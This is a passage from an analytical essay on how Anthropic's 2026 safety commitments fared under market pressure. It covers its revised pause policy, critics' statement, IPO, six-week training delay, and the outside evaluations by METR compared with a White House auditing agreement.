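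Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change to TIME, arguing that stopping would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Kaplan has a point, since a pause by one developer does little if others soon offer the same abilities. But competitors were pressing ahead in 2023 too, and a commitment that lapses when it puts the developer at a disadvantage gives customers little to rely on.

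The company suffered no visible penalty in the market. The users who moved to Claude a few days later, during the Pentagon dispute, probably either had not read the new policy or thought the dispute mattered more. A public dispute over surveillance is easy to follow, but the conditions under which a company would stop training a model take much longer to understand. If customers notice only the dispute, a safety brand gives a developer much more reason to win public disputes than to keep its technical promises.

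Critics tried to draw more attention to the broken promise. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The group accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

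Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Most investors would have decided before they saw the statement, so the sale cannot be used to measure its effect, but they had weeks to consider the February decision and 93 pages of warnings.

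On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. One would not expect this from a company driven only by greed. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

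If the new model would add $10 billion a year in profit, the six-week delay cost about $1.2 billion, three times what the hypothetical developer would spend to prevent a frequent scandal. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that analysts might judge a listed Anthropic slow and "too safe". Amodei accepted that risk in the company's second week on the market.

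Amodei's motive is harder to establish. The delay followed public criticism, so Anthropic may have been defending its brand, and it had already received the investors' money. The delay didn't affect products already on sale. It may also have cost less than it seems, since Anthropic had told investors that it had underestimated how much computing it needed, and a company short of computing can use the time to serve paying customers. Still, founders who cared only about revenue would have had little reason to announce the delay so soon after the listing. It is probably better evidence that the founders had convictions and the power to act on them than that customers pressured them. Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, and asked for mandatory testing for every developer.

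Outside evaluators let customers check such claims without trusting the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their findings and ask them to delay publication.

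METR soon showed that it was willing to embarrass its host, Anthropic. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that published only praise would have been worth less to customers and investors. But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The finding was about the speed of research, not misuse, so it is too early to know how these evaluators would report a weak safeguard against criminals.

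Both companies gave the evaluators access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it. The nuclear operators' inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close a plant, but METR has no such backing. The developers that most need inspection have the least reason to invite it. In December 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including Meta and SpaceX, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement would cover two of the developers with poor grades, though it is voluntary and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not part of the agreement.
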